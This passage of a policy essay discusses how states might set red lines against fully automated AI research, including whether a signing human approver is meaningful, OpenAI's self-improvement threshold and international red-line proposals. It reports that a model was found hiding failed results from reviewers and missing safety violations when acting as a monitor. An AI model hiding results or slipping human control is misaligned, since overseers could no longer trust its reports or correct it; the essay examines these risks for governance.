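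They expect talks between states to sharpen the line over time. The superpowers did agree on a definition of "heavy" missiles, but it took them seven years, and AI companies may reach the line sooner than that.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line. That works only if the rival recognises the sabotage. Some of the attacks recommended in *Superintelligence Strategy* look like ordinary bugs, because training often goes wrong by itself. A developer that blames a failed run on faulty chips will fix them and start again, without learning that anyone objected.

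### Is a person who approves enough?

A red line at "no people" has the appeal of a ban at zero, because a person is either involved or not. But a company could easily evade it by keeping one person. If AI systems do all the research and a manager presses a button to start each training run, the process is not fully autonomous, so someone reading the line literally could say the company had not crossed it.

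Hendrycks and colleagues warn that human control in military command could shrink to a reflexive "accept, accept, accept". They also write that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion, so a rough check on whether approval means anything is how much it slows the process. If a fleet of AIs takes 30 days to design and train its successor, and a manager spends one day reading a summary before signing, the review adds about 3% to the time and can hardly involve much inspection.

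A treaty could make the line more exact by requiring a named person to approve in writing any training of a model above a certain size. A missing signature would be a breach, regardless of what the model could do. The approver would have a reason to be careful, because investigators would know whom to ask if something went wrong. This would at least stop AI systems from starting large training runs unnoticed.

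The rule would do much less to keep people in charge of the research. The approver might depend on AI systems to explain and check the proposal. According to Faisal, the AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. When the model itself reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the written chain of thought. An approver who relied on such reviews could sign in good faith and still miss a serious problem. A company could also add signatures afterwards, and a foreign state would have no way to tell.

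Evaluators inside the company could test the approvers by planting serious flaws in some proposals. An approver who reads carefully enough to catch half of such flaws has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses would be good evidence that an approver is signing proposals without reading them carefully. But regulators would have to choose a pass mark, which puts a number back into the rule, and a rival state would have to trust the evaluators.

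OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, avoids the problem because its threshold does not depend on human approval. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI says it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

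A post on the forum LessWrong in May 2026 called this red line "fundamentally flawed". The speed test would come very late, because at four weeks a generation, a company that waited three months to confirm the pace would have built three new generations. A fifth of the time is also a point on a scale, so a company that needed six weeks instead of four could carry on. The company decides what counts as a generation. The test for a superhuman scientist could come earlier, but people would disagree about which model passed it. OpenAI enforces the threshold on itself and can rewrite it, so it gives a rival government little assurance.

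More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, asking states to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers' examples include a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Under this wording, a manager's approval counts as authorisation even if the manager hasn't reviewed what they are approving.

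Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on a stricter version in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human "approval and assistance". Under this wording, approval alone is not enough. But assistance can range from designing half the experiments to choosing a file name, so it is again unclear where to draw the line.

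### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened a response to fully automated AI research. One may have done so privately, as Kissinger did over the submarine base in Cuba. A private warning can deter if the other side believes it, but third countries can't help enforce a line they don't know about.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has come closest to stating such a line. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported his warning that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". He attached no threat, so his proposal is a principle and not yet a red line.

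Burnham's phrase combines a categorical trigger ("no human") with a quantitative one ("little"). He does not specify which he means in his four proposed guardrails. They would require that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in; that developers disclose risks and report incidents; that independent experts check how developers manage risks; and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

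A person who only signs would fail the first guardrail if it were taken seriously, because someone who does not understand the work cannot tell when it is going wrong. But understanding is a matter of degree, and the AI Security Institute's letter suggests that people are losing it. According to Faisal, the institute told Burnham that developers have no known method of ensuring that a model consistently acts as they intend. Companies may already be failing the guardrail if it is read strictly, though a signature would satisfy a loose reading.

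In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a narrower principle, that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up anything it was using, but a similar promise about AI research would restrict work that American and Chinese companies are competing to automate.

Burnham hopes to turn his principle into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His office has promised details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Those standards could specify how much of the research a person must understand before approving it, and who outside the company may check.
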